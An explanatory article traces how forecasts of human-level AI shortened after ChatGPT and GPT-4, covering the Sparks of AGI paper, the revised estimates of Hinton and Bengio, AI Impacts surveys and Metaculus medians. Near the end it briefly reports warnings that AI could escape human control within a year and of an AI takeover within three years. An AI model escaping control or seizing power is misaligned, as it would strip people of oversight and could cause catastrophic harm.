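# How AI Timelines Shortened After ChatGPT and GPT-4

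## What did ChatGPT and GPT-4 show about the pace of AI?

AI timelines are estimates of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, most often one comparable to a human's. Researchers have made such estimates for decades, and many revised theirs sharply after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot, on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4, a more powerful model, on 14 March 2023. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from vast quantities of text to predict the next word and writes by repeating that prediction. GPT-4 is itself an LLM. Whether the releases justified earlier dates depends partly on how much they showed that specialists had not already seen.

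### What a timeline contains

A careful forecaster spreads probabilities over years. Suppose she gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 75% by 2070, leaving 25% for later or never. Her median date is 2045, because she thinks human-level AI is as likely as not to arrive by then. News reports tend to give only the median, so they can miss large changes in a forecast. After a surprising release, for example, she could double her probability of arrival by 2030 to 20% without changing her median.

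An aggregate forecast combines many people's estimates into one, and the result depends on how they are combined. If three forecasters give median dates of 2030, 2040 and 2100, the middle date is 2040, but the average is about 2057. Another method averages their probabilities year by year and takes the date at which the average reaches 50%. An aggregate can also move because new people join the group, even if nobody changes their mind. Surveys of researchers produce aggregates, and so does Metaculus, an online platform that continuously combines its users' forecasts.

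Forecast dates also depend on what is being forecast. Most people use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean AI that matches humans across a broad range of cognitive tasks, but the details vary widely. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* recalls that in 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. A later test, often credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to walk into a stranger's home and make coffee. The Marketing AI Institute points out that OpenAI has used two definitions, systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and systems "generally smarter than humans". The large surveys of AI researchers ask instead about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do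 every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

A program with no body might be generally smarter than humans and still fail the coffee test, which requires a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Doing "most" work is also a much lower bar than doing "every task". So two people who agree completely about the technology can give dates decades apart, and readers learn little from a forecast unless its author says what would count as the event.

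### Two releases and two letters

OpenAI released ChatGPT online as a free research preview. It made the chatbot by further training a model from its GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022, on conversation (OpenAI, 2022). Human trainers wrote dialogues in which they played both the user and the assistant. They then ranked alternative answers from the model, and OpenAI used the rankings to train the chatbot to give answers that people preferred. OpenAI had already used nearly the same method on an earlier model, InstructGPT. It compared the two models on a trick question about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. InstructGPT's answer treated the visit as real and described him as very excited to be there, while ChatGPT's answer noted that he had died in 1506. OpenAI also warned that ChatGPT wrote plausible nonsense and could fail a question but answer it correctly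 after a slight rewording.

OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to attract much attention. Some employees bet on how many people would use it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an account that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) reposted. ChatGPT reached a million users in five days. Thompson (2022), in *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT*, reports 100 million users after two months.

ChatGPT mostly made existing AI more accessible. In MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built from the people who made it* (2023), Liam Fedus, who worked on ChatGPT, said the team had not wanted to oversell it as "a big fundamental advance". His colleagues John Schulman and Jan Leike likewise described a model that was easier to use than its predecessors but not fundamentally more capable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recalled that the underlying model had been available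 to outside developers for about ten months, and that he had half expected one of them to build the chatbot first.

A specialist who had spent 2022 working with GPT-3.5 therefore had little reason to change their AGI forecast when ChatGPT was released on 30 November. Many researchers had not worked with GPT-3.5, and for them ChatGPT was new evidence of what AI could do. The public's enthusiasm could also affect the pace of AI by attracting investment. Fortune (2025) reported that by 2025 companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing hardware, and that predictions of imminent AGI helped them justify the expense.

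Unlike ChatGPT, GPT-4 marked an advance in capability. OpenAI said that users would barely notice the difference from GPT-3.5 in casual conversation but would see it once a task became complex enough. On a simulated bar exam, the test that American lawyers must pass, GPT-4 scored in the top 10% of test takers and GPT-3.5 in the bottom 10%, according to OpenAI figures reported by Fortune (2023). GPT-4 also accepted images as well as text. Its existence did not surprise people who followed the field. Fortune (2023) noted a day after the release that rumors of the model had circulated for a year or more, though people could only guess wildly at what it would be.

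ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released fifteen weeks apart, which could easily have misled outsiders about how fast AI was improving. ChatGPT's underlying model dated from early 2022, and researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, were already testing a version of GPT-4 that September, before ChatGPT's release. OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-3, came out in May 2020, well over two years before GPT-4, whether one dates GPT-4 from those tests or from its release. A sound reason for shortening a timeline had to come from how much better GPT-4 was than people had expected by then, not from the timing of product launches.

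Two public appeals followed. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its opening, reproduced in Berlinski's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, warns of "profound risks to society and humanity" from AI with "human-competitive intelligence". Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* (2023) reported that other experts thought such fears remote, and a distraction from the biased decisions and lost jobs that existing systems were already causing. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind these models, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI,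 Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neither text gives a date for AGI, so a signature shows that the signer was worried but is weak evidence of when they expected anything to happen.

### Microsoft's "Sparks of AGI"

*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Bubeck, Chandrasekaran et al., 2023), also published in March 2023, made the fullest early case that GPT-4 was a step towards AGI. Its 155 pages describe months of experiments by fourteen authors, all from Microsoft, led by the machine-learning theorist Sébastien Bubeck and including Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research. Under non-disclosure agreements, they used an early version of GPT-4 that had not yet been fine-tuned to avoid hate speech and misinformation.

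Researchers usually measure such a system with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Bubeck explained in Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023) why the team did not rely on benchmarks. They did not know what text GPT-4 had been trained on, so it might have included the questions and answers. BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, contains a hidden code meant to detect this, and GPT-4 had learned the code. Bubeck also found the existing benchmarks too easy. He thought exams for humans were misleading for a different reason. GPT-4 outscored every human user on a website's mock Amazon interview for software engineers, but an interviewer assumes that the candidate will remember today's conversation tomorrow, and GPT-4 would not.

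So the team invented tasks that they believed nobody had put online. In June 2023, the radio programme This American Life went through three of them with the authors in an episode called *Greetings, People Of Earth*.

- They asked for a stable way to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. ChatGPT proposed balancing the nail on the bottle and placing the eggs on the nail. GPT-4 laid the book flat, arranged the eggs on it in a three-by-three square to spread the weight, and added the laptop, the bottle and finally the nail.
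- Bubeck asked for a drawing of a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams from code. The model had learned from words alone. Its code produced a crude but recognisable animal, with an oval body, rectangular legs and a small yellow horn. His colleague Ece Kamar suspected that it had memorised a picture. The team then deleted the horn from the code, turned the animal round and gave the result to a fresh session, which put a horn back on the head.
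- Lee set a puzzle about what other people believe. John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box while he is away. GPT-4 answered that John would expect the cat in the basket and Mark would expect it in the box, and added that the cat thinks it is in the box.

The horn example is the strongest of these because it includes a check against the most obvious alternative explanation. The cat puzzle is the weakest, because psychologists have given children versions of it since the 1980s, and training data drawn from much of the internet surely included some of them.

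Bubeck and colleagues called GPT-4 a first step towards more general systems. They defined AGI by abilities "including reasoning, planning, and the ability to learn from experience", as quoted by Axios, all at human level or above. Bubeck acknowledged that GPT-4 fell short of that standard. It could not plan. Given a sum and asked which single digit to change to reach a different total, it guessed instead of trying the options, then made more mistakes in justifying the guess. It kept no memory between sessions, and users could not teach it anything lasting. It made elementary arithmetic errors and confidently placed a McDonald's at the wrong gate of Seattle's airport. Bubeck was willing to call it "lowercase" AGI, but said it lacked the memory and learning needed for the uppercase term.

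As a doctoral student, he thought a machine might beat people at Go around the end of the 2010s and handle language perhaps twenty years after that. In his view, both had happened by the end of the 2010s. He added that nobody could be sure the acceleration would continue.

### The objections

Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Metz (2023), in *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, that big companies were turning the research paper into "PR pitches". He pointed out that the authors themselves called their approach subjective and informal. A reader who sees a handful of impressive answers cannot tell how many dull ones were left out. Bubeck's complaint about benchmarks is fair, since a fresh question guards against memorised answers, but a single question yields no success rate. A hundred new stacking puzzles, scored by people who did not know which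 system had answered, would have met both concerns.

Even the results on new questions are weaker evidence because OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's training data. Bubeck was sure that no TikZ drawing of a unicorn existed online, largely because he could not imagine why anyone would make one, and he said that further experiments had confirmed this. Outsiders could not search the training data to check.

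Outside experts also could not rerun the tests to verify the claims, because the researchers had used an early version of GPT-4, according to the Deccan Herald's printing of Metz's story. Microsoft described the public version as less powerful. If a critic asked the public model to draw the unicorn and got a poor result, the researchers could answer, perhaps truthfully, that their model had been better.

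Microsoft had also invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, called the paper's title controversial in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) and traced the authors' early access to that investment. In their defence, the authors say they began as doubters. Lee had worried that Microsoft was spending too much on the technology, and the mathematician Ronen Eldan had thought language models were just good at bluffing until long mathematical conversations with GPT-4 changed his mind. These accounts sound sincere and probably deserve some weight, but less than an independent test would, because the authors have a stake in the outcome. Bubeck and Lee also weakened their case by telling Metz that they chose the title to capture other researchers' imagination.

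Better data would not have satisfied some critics. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Metz that people, including experts, anthropomorphise any complicated machine, and that ranking AI against humans like contestants in a game show was the wrong way to think about it. In the Siebel School's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023), the computer scientist Talia Ringer granted that the paper showed "some interesting phenomena" but objected to its "really over-the-top claims". Ringer was concerned that such praise encourages people to trust systems that are still deeply flawed.

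### The claim in late 2026

Doubts that language models would lead to AGI lasted well beyond 2023. Fortune reported in March 2025 that over three-quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. Later that year, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Three years on, ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be* that the recurring faults of language models are inherent in the technology.

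In 2023, Bubeck told Microsoft Research that GPT-4 could not prove theorems beyond the reach of human mathematicians. He said that doing so would be "a very clean and clear demonstration", and that he found it plausible but not certain that a later system would manage it. AI systems have since proved theorems that human mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. The veteran researcher who told This American Life that next-word prediction might get "not much better than it is now" was wrong about what AI built on language models would later do.

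That does not refute Marcus or the survey's respondents, because they meant human-level ability in all fields and mathematics is only one. It does bear out the judgement in the Sparks paper that mattered most for timelines, that GPT-4 was an early step and much more capable systems would follow. The paper's other claim, that the model of September 2022 already had a kind of general intelligence, is still about as hard to assess, because it depends on what one means by "intelligence" and on experiments with a model that outsiders could not examine.

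## Why did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio change their dates?

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist in 2023. They won it for deep learning, the method behind both ChatGPT and GPT-4. Deep learning trains neural networks, which are programs that learn by changing the strengths of connections between simple units. Hinton and Bengio had worked on these networks since the decades when most of their colleagues thought them hopeless. Few people were better placed to foresee ChatGPT, but both had expected human-level AI to take a long time. In 2023 each gave a new estimate of five to twenty years, though they had different reasons for it and were not equally confident in it.

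### What Hinton said, and about what

In 2016, an interviewer asked Hinton how long machines would need to reach human-level abilities. Business Insider reported that he answered "More than five years" and refused to go further because he did not think anyone could see much beyond that. The longer estimates that news reports quote are his recollections in 2023 of what he used to think, after he had changed his mind.

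Geoffrey Hinton told CBS News that until quite recently he had expected "general purpose AI" in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 years or less. The interview was published on 25 March 2023, eleven days after GPT-4's release, in *"Godfather Of Artificial Intelligence" Weighs In On The Past And Potential Of AI* (CBS News, 2023). A transcript posted online as *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* includes the next exchange, which the article omits. The interviewer asked whether five years was a silly guess, and Hinton said he "wouldn't completely rule that possibility out now", though a few years earlier he would have said "no way".

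On 1 May the New York Times reported that Hinton had left Google. He told the paper that he used to think AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away" (quoted in Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*), and that he obviously no longer thought so. Two days later he tweeted, "I now predict five to 20 years but without much confidence". In the rest of the tweet, quoted in The Next Web's *When will AGI arrive?* (2023), he said he might be "totally wrong about digital intelligence overtaking us" and that nobody really knew, which was why people should worry now. That same week he gave a similar estimate to Lazarus, writing in The Spectator, but described "maybe 20 years, maybe five years" as what "many people think".

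In about five weeks, Hinton's account of his old estimate had changed from 20 to 50 years to 30 to 50 years or longer. This may partly be because the first figure was for general-purpose AI, which might be no better than a person at anything, and the second was for AI smarter than people, which one would expect to come later. He may also have remembered his old estimate differently the second time. The change in his forecast looks bigger if one starts from the May figure, as The Next Web did when it wrote that he had "dramatically accelerated" his forecast.

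Hinton's new range is also vaguer than it looks, because he gave no probability that the answer lay inside it. In his Romanes Lecture in early 2024, he gave a probability of 0.5 that AI would get smarter than humans in the next 20 years. That puts his median date around 2044, whereas someone who had read "five to 20 years" as a range that very probably held the answer would have guessed the mid-2030s. The lecture was therefore closer to a lengthening of his timeline than to the further shortening that Analytics India Magazine took it for.

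### Jokes, connections and copies

Hinton explained himself most fully in PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI*, broadcast on 9 May 2023. He began with PaLM, a Google large language model he had tried "a year or two ago". He had long used jokes to test whether a machine understood what was going on, and he was "slightly shocked" that PaLM could explain why his were funny. His doubts therefore started with PaLM, before ChatGPT's release.

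Hinton then compared ChatGPT with the brain. The model had about a trillion connections and the brain has about 100 trillion, yet he estimated that the model held thousands of times more common-sense knowledge than any person. Even if it held only one thousand times more, it would be storing 100,000 times as much per connection, because it had a hundredth as many connections. He inferred that these models have a better procedure for adjusting their connections than whatever the brain uses.

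The ease with which digital models share what they learn finally convinced Hinton a couple of months before the interview. Engineers can run 10,000 copies of one model on different machines and give each copy different data. Because the copies start out identical, they can pool what they have learned by exchanging their connection strengths, at trillions of bits a second. People have to put what they know into sentences, which he estimated carry a few hundred bits a second at best.

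These arguments concern when AI will match people and how far it will then surpass them. The joke test bears on the timing. If understanding a joke was one of the hard parts, and a machine had done it by 2022, then less remained to be done than Hinton had supposed. But it is a single test, and he chose it himself.

The comparison with the brain is less directly related to timing. Hinton told PBS that for about 50 years he had assumed digital intelligence would improve as people made it more like the brain. If that was right, progress depended on discovering how the brain learns, and nobody could say when that would happen. If the models already learn better than brains do, progress doesn't depend on that discovery.

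But the comparison is shaky. "Thousands of times" was a guess, and in a talk the week before, according to MIT Sloan, Hinton had put it at a thousand. A brain also uses its connections to see, hear and move a body, so dividing the facts a person knows by 100 trillion is a poor measure of how well the brain learns. The models are also trained on far more text than a person can read. Bengio later told the US Senate that ChatGPT had been trained in a few months on what would take a person tens of thousands of lifetimes of daily reading. With that much text, even a mediocre way of learning would produce a great deal of knowledge.

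Hinton's partial answer to this was that these systems learn new things very quickly once trained, according to *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023). That is true within a conversation, but Microsoft's researchers had found that GPT-4 retained nothing for the next one.

The sharing of connection strengths seems to have affected Hinton most, but it is the weakest reason for an earlier date. Computers could already copy numbers in 1990, so this ability was not new. Sharing had also helped produce the models that impressed him, so a forecaster who has accounted for how good those models are should not shorten the date again because of how they were trained. It is a much better reason to think that AI will not stop at the human level.

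Others who had seen the same systems were not persuaded. Nick Frosst, a protégé of Hinton's who co-founded the language-model company Cohere, told CBS News for the same report that he did not think "the technology we're building today naturally leads to artificial general intelligence".

### Bengio and deliberate reasoning

Bengio, then scientific director of Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, described his change of mind in an August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. Before ChatGPT, he recalled, human-level AI had seemed "decades to centuries away". He had read a draft of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book about losing control of superhuman machines, and had followed the argument but did not feel it had much to do with his own work.

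When Yoshua Bengio first tried ChatGPT, he looked for its failures. He found odd cases that made it incoherent, and took them as a sign that it was still far from "system 2" abilities, the psychologists' term for slow, deliberate reasoning. But over the next month or two he grew more and more impressed. He concluded that the best systems had more or less mastered language and were essentially passing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a text conversation. He had not expected this at all. Then GPT-4 came out and was visibly better at system 2 tasks. By August 2023 he estimated that human-level AI would arrive in "5 to 20 years with 90% confidence".

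He was struck that OpenAI had probably done it without any new idea. As far as he could tell, GPT-4's basic design was the same as before, and the company had only used more computing power, trained for longer, or found more or better data.

Hinton told The New Yorker Radio Hour in 2023 that most AI researchers had expected something as good as ChatGPT and GPT-4 in perhaps 10 or 20 years, and human-level AI in perhaps 50. If the first milestone arrives 10 to 20 years early and nothing else changes, human-level AI is still 30 to 40 years away. To reach his estimate of 5 to 20 years, Hinton also had to believe that the remaining progress would take less time than it had seemed.

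Bengio had thought that human-level AI still required at least one major invention, a way to make neural networks reason deliberately, and he had spent years looking for it. No one can predict when an invention will come, so an estimate that depends on one can stretch to centuries. But if a bigger version of the same design reasons better, the invention may not be necessary, and companies can simply buy what they need. If it is necessary, Bengio thought it might be close, because he had been working for over two years on a training method that could supply it. He could therefore expect human-level AI fairly soon without deciding whether the invention was necessary.

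Both parts of this argument are uncertain. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's design, so Bengio had to guess that it contained nothing new, and he called this only "likely". Outsiders could not judge how promising his own method was, and researchers are often too hopeful about work they have not finished. Bengio conceded that there were still arguments for missing ingredients, some of them in his own papers. In the same essay he warned everyone in the debate, himself included, against overconfidence. Yet 90% is a high probability to put on a 15-year window, especially since The Next Web quoted him that May doubting that anyone could know "how many years, how many decades" it would take.

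Bengio's forecast was very different from Hinton's. Bengio gave human-level AI at least a 90% chance of arriving within 20 years. A few months later, Hinton gave AI smarter than people a 50% chance over the same length of time. Hinton's target was harder to reach, which explains some of the gap, but probably not all of it if, as both men believed, AI would surpass people soon after reaching the human level.

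Bengio's new estimate is easier to establish than his old one. *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023), submitted to a Senate subcommittee on 25 July, gives two versions of his old view. Human-level AI was "decades or even centuries away" in the summary, and between a few decades and a century away in the main text. On the radio he gave a figure of about 50 years, but he was speaking for AI researchers in general. His new estimate varies much less: a few years to a couple of decades in the testimony, "as few as five years" on the radio, and 5 to 20 years in the essay. Going from 50 years to a dozen is a large revision, but going from centuries to a dozen years would mean that his whole picture of the field had been wrong.

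### LeCun's reading

Bengio told the senators that all three Turing laureates had revised their estimates, and that LeCun too now thought a few years to a couple of decades was plausible. This was Bengio's summary, and LeCun himself put things rather differently when he wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that large language models were an off-ramp on the highway to human-level AI.

LeCun could expect human-level AI within 20 years and still deny that ChatGPT had brought it much closer, because he thought it would have to come from a different design. According to Bengio's testimony, Hinton believed that researchers probably already had all the necessary ingredients, while LeCun and Bengio believed that researchers had mostly worked out intuition but were still missing parts of reasoning. In LeCun's view, ChatGPT was intuition on a vast scale. A bigger model would be more fluent and contain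 more knowledge, but it would still lack those parts of reasoning.

LeCun and Bengio differed over how to interpret GPT-4's progress. Its better answers could have come from the beginnings of real reasoning, which LeCun thought scale could not produce, or from a broader stock of patterns, which would have left the gap as wide as ever. A person reading the answers in 2023 could not easily tell which. Bengio himself wrote that ChatGPT could usually produce "the appearance of reasoning".

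Hinton, Bengio and LeCun disagreed more openly about danger. AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* reported that LeCun did not share Hinton's pessimism. Bengio told The New Yorker Radio Hour that he and Hinton said the opposite of LeCun about the risk of losing control of future systems. Danger is a separate question from dates, since someone can expect human-level AI soon and look forward to it.

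### Their later dates

Hinton gave roughly the same estimate for two years. In April 2025 he told CBS that superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people, was 4 to 19 years away, as PPC Land reported. Fortune, citing the same interview, reported that AGI could arrive in 10 years or less. That August, CNN's *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* (2025) quoted him as saying of AGI, "A reasonable bet is sometime between five and 20 years". Because this was the same range he gave in May 2023, the dates it implied had moved two years later, from 2028–2043 to 2030–2045.

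In May 2026, Hinton told a conference in New York that AI would surpass the best mathematicians within a decade and that something to match Einstein might come within 20 years (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*). Given what AI systems proved in the next six months, his ten-year estimate for mathematics already looks much too long.

Much shorter figures were attributed to Hinton that autumn, but most of them were not dates for human-level AI. Mathrubhumi's *AI-യെ നിയന്ത്രണ വിധേയമാക്കണോ?* (2026), an Indian news report, said he warned US lawmakers that AI could escape human control within a year. The "one or two years" in Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) was the time he thought might be left to prepare regulation and safety testing.

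In November a headline in the Danish tabloid B.T. said that Hinton was warning that AI would kill us in three years, but that figure came from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Christiano told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within that time. The B.T. article, Sanganee (2026), *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer*, quotes Hinton as saying that he had been telling people AI would become smarter than us, maybe within 10 years, and was frightened when he heard Christiano say it might be 18 months. Field adds that Hinton now admits superintelligence is closer than he ever believed. Hinton's own latest figure is thus about ten years, but he no longer seems comfortable with it.

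In *AI Is at a Turning Point*, Bengio (2026) called that year's cybersecurity incidents a real-world preview of losing control of AI. In September, he and Hinton joined scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automating AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*). Neither warning replaced Bengio's August 2023 estimate, which gave a 90% chance that human-level AI would arrive between 2028 and 2043. An arrival before August 2028 would fall in the remaining 10%.

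## How far did surveys and forecasting platforms move?

Answers that people wrote down before ChatGPT are better evidence of how far opinion moved than Hinton's and Bengio's old estimates, which they reconstructed from memory. The largest collection of such answers comes from AI Impacts, a research group that asked AI researchers nearly the same questions in 2016, from June to August 2022, and in October 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the last two surveys.

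### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts received replies from 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, all of whom had recently published at a leading AI conference or in a leading journal. It asked some of them about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and others about the full automation of labor (FAOL). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) defines FAOL as the point when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than people. HLMI sets the same standard for every task. AI Impacts told respondents to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to say when such machines would be feasible, whether or not anyone would use them.

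Each respondent gave three probabilities, each paired with a date. To combine these answers into one forecast, AI Impacts fitted a gamma curve to each person's three points (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). A gamma curve rises smoothly from zero towards 100%, and two adjustable numbers set when and how steeply it rises. AI Impacts then averaged the curves year by year. The 50% date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

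This method gives sceptics a lot of influence over the date. If four in ten respondents see almost no chance of HLMI this century, the other six must give it an average probability of 83% before the combined curve reaches 50%.

| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
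| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 50% date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier in about fourteen months, after moving by only one year in the previous six years. The 50% date for FAOL moved 48 years earlier, but that figure overstates the change. Researchers in 2022 had put FAOL 26 years later than researchers in 2016, so more than half of the 48 years only reversed that move. The combined curve for FAOL is also very flat, rising by about half a percentage point a year from 2037 to 2116. If every respondent's probabilities rose by 5 percentage points, the 50% date would move at least ten years earlier.

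The 10% dates moved less. The one for HLMI became two years earlier, moving to 2027, which was still later than the 2025 that researchers had given in 2016. Few of the researchers surveyed in 2023 were probably as confident as Bengio, who that August gave human-level AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2043. Their combined forecast did not reach 50% until 2047.

### Is the 13-year shift real?

AI Impacts also asked researchers when AI would manage particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. Thirty-two of these tasks appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The dates by which researchers gave AI a 50% chance of managing them moved only 1.0 year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. If researchers had concluded that AI was advancing much faster, one might expect these nearer milestones to have moved by more than a year.

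This is partly because the dates for most of these tasks had little room to move. In 2022, researchers expected many of the tasks around 2027, so those dates could not move 13 years earlier. More than a year also passed between the surveys. Counting that time, the average expected wait for a task fell by about two years, which is a fair amount for a task five or ten years off.

The tasks whose forecasts moved are also roughly the ones that ChatGPT and GPT-4 should have affected. Grace and colleagues tested each change among respondents who had received the same question wording. Seven of the 32 changes were statistically significant, all towards earlier dates. Five of the seven involve language: writing a bestseller, transcribing speech, translating speech in a new language, and answering two kinds of open question. The forecast for proving publishable mathematical theorems did not move at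 all, which is harder to explain by a lack of room to shorten, since researchers thought it was decades away.

The wording of the question is a more serious problem. AI Impacts asked half the respondents how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. It asked the other half how likely HLMI was to exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. The two questions should give the same answer, but in 2023 the first group put the 50% date 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. This 17-year gap is wider than the 13-year shift.

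Grace and colleagues have good replies to this. Even the longer figure of 34 years was below the 37 years that both wordings combined had given in 2022. Among people asked to name years, the typical answer fell by about 12 years. If opinion had not changed, a difference that large would occur by chance in about one in ten thousand surveys. AI Impacts also split its respondents evenly between the two wordings, so the effect of wording should largely cancel when the two surveys are compared. The gap between wordings is therefore a much stronger reason to distrust 2047 as a date than to doubt that dates moved.

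The gap between HLMI and FAOL is larger still. Every survey put FAOL more than 60 years later than HLMI, although the two describe almost the same state of affairs. Grace and colleagues do not know why. They note that respondents had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers before they gave a date for FAOL, and thinking about specific jobs may have brought obstacles to mind. The 2023 forecasts even put the automation of surgery and of AI research later than HLMI, which would include both.

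The change in who was surveyed seems to explain little of the shift. AI Impacts drew its 2022 sample from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and added three more conferences and a journal in 2023. Respondents who had published at the original two gave a date for HLMI within about three months of the others' date. For FAOL the difference was about six years, which is small compared with the 48-year change between surveys.

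Of the people AI Impacts contacted, 17% replied in 2022 and 15% in 2023, when it offered each of them $50. Researchers with over 1,000 citations and those who worked in industry were less likely to reply, but Grace and colleagues found little sign that this affected the forecast dates. They also report that only 7.6% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive. Enthusiasts and alarmists therefore did not dominate the sample, but most people were answering a question they had seldom considered, which would explain why the wording mattered so much.

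### The weak baseline of 2022

The psychiatrist and writer Scott Alexander criticized the 2022 answers in *Through a Glass Darkly*, which compared the predicted dates for tasks with what AI had done by mid-2023. The 2016 group did well. Its errors were small, and its dates were too early about as often as too late. The 2022 group answered identically worded questions, but its dates were too late for all nine tasks that AI had achieved by then.

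AI had already done some of those tasks when the researchers answered. A program called Pluribus beat champion poker players in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected AI to be able to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. They may have thought a question about an old achievement was a trick, so Alexander also looked at five tasks that ChatGPT was the first to achieve, less than four months after the survey closed. The researchers had expected these to take between four and ten years.

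His explanation is that people tend to give a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever year they are asked. A task that seems hard but possible is "six years away" in 2016 and again in 2022. The task forecasts partly fit this. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical date moved three years later, rather than the six his explanation predicts. The HLMI forecast does not fit, because it stayed at about 2060.

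Alexander relied on judges to decide when AI had achieved each task, and others might disagree with a few of their decisions. But if researchers in 2022 had missed some of what AI could already do, as his result suggests, then part of the 13-year shift in 2023 came from their learning about earlier progress. Many of them may have learned about it through ChatGPT.

AI Impacts has since run another survey. In *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, AlexChalk (2025) asked online for newer figures. Grace replied in July 2025 that the 2024 results "should be out soon", and in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, dated October 2025, she still described them as coming soon.

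### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus users can change their forecasts at any time, so the platform shows when opinion moved as well as how far. In its two best-known AI questions, which are easy to confuse, users forecast when a single system will first pass a list of tests. According to Alexander, a "weakly general" AI must pass the SAT, an American college-entrance exam, interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. For the "general AI" question, which news reports usually treat as the AGI forecast, a system must answer specialist questions from every field, do well in job interviews for programmers and assemble a Lego model. Both questions also require the system to pass a Turing test and be able to explain its choices. Both standards are lower than HLMI, and a system could meet either without being able to do most people's jobs.

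Metaculus opened *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) in January 2020. According to Alexander, the median forecast began at 2055 and dropped to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3 that year. It then climbed back by about 15 years, for no reason he could find. Around April 2022 it fell steeply again, to below its previous low. When he wrote in June 2023, neither ChatGPT nor GPT-4 had moved it much.

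Most commenters on the site attributed the fall in April 2022 to PaLM, the Google model whose explanations of jokes had shocked Hinton. DeepMind followed in May with Gato, a single model that could play Atari games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm. One user wrote that Google could now turn money into better AI almost automatically, and that the process was "not blocked by theoretical breakthroughs anymore". GPT-4 led Bengio to much the same conclusion about a year later.

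The Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023) noted that the Metaculus median was January 2026 by July 2023. By Alexander's figures, the median had fallen about 22 years from its peak, and at least 15 years of that drop came before anyone outside OpenAI and its partners had used ChatGPT.

Metaculus opened its AGI question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), that August. Alexander says that its median and the one for weakly general AI more or less moved together. But Grace and colleagues report that the AGI median was 2039 in 2023, and by late 2024 it was January 2032. If the 2039 figure is right, the median moved about seven years earlier after ChatGPT's release. The claim that Metaculus had already moved by the time of the release is well supported for weakly general AI but only partly true for AGI.

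Neither date has kept falling since then.

| When the forecast stood | Median for weakly general AI | Median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | January 2026 | |
| Late 2024 | December 2026 | January 2032 |
| Early 2025 | | April 2030 |
| Mid-2025 | May 2027 | |
| February 2026 | | April 2033 |
| Mid-2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
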